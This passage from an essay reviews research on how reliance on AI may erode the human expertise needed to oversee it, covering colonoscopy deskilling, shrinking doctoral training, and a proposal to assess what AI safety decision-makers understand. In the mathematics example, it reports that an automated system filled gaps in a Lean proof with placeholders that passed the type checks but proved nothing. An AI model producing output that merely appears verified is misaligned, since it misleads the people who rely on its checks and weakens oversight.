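Delegated trust requires people who can notice when it is no longer deserved, and using AI may leave fewer people able to do so. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) reports an early sign of this at four Polish centres that had begun using an AI to highlight growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found growths that can turn into cancer 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards.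 The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have contributed to the fall.

*The Industrialization of Research* describes how this could happen to science as a whole. If an AI does in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, institutions will be tempted to train fewer students. Output rises at first, but later too few scientists know enough to correct the AI. People may then need AI to explain new theories as well as to find them, so they would depend on it both for answers and for the means of judging those answers.

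*Automation Without Understanding* describes the same danger in American mathematics. In 2026, George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in the subject. Budget cuts explain much of this, but the essay also blames the assumption that people need not be paid for what machines can do. The essay gives an example of why trained people still matter. After an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026, a research team had an automated system translate the argument into Lean. The system filled gaps with placeholders that passed the software's type checks but proved nothing, so someone without the relevant training could easily have accepted the result.

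The essay calls for public institutions that can test leading AI systems without depending on the companies that build them, and for AI systems to state the claims behind important recommendations in a form that a computer can check. It acknowledges that such checks can't catch false premises or wrong goals.

Institutions could also check what their own decision-makers understand. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* proposes that anyone who approves a powerful AI system should describe in writing their understanding of the system and its surroundings, the argument that it is safe, the decision itself, and their reasons for framing the decision that way. They would have to show that they can explain each of these, reason about it, predict what would happen in new circumstances, challenge it and revise it. An official who merely repeats a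 safety report would probably fail the last three. These checks matter more now that AI can write safety reports that look coherent even if nobody understands them.

The proposal allows justified deference, so no one person has to understand everything. For the most critical decisions, its developers expect the understanding to be spread over many people and documents, much as it was among Hardwig's 99 physicists. They tried the method on an imaginary robotics company that wanted an AI to write its robots' software. Working out what the company needed to understand led them to change the system's design as well as the safety argument. They wrote tests for the decision-makers but have not yet tried them on anyone, so it is unclear whether the tests would distinguish real understanding from a well-prepared answer. They also found that a company in this position would need the AI developer's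 safety analysis, which AI developers do not currently provide.
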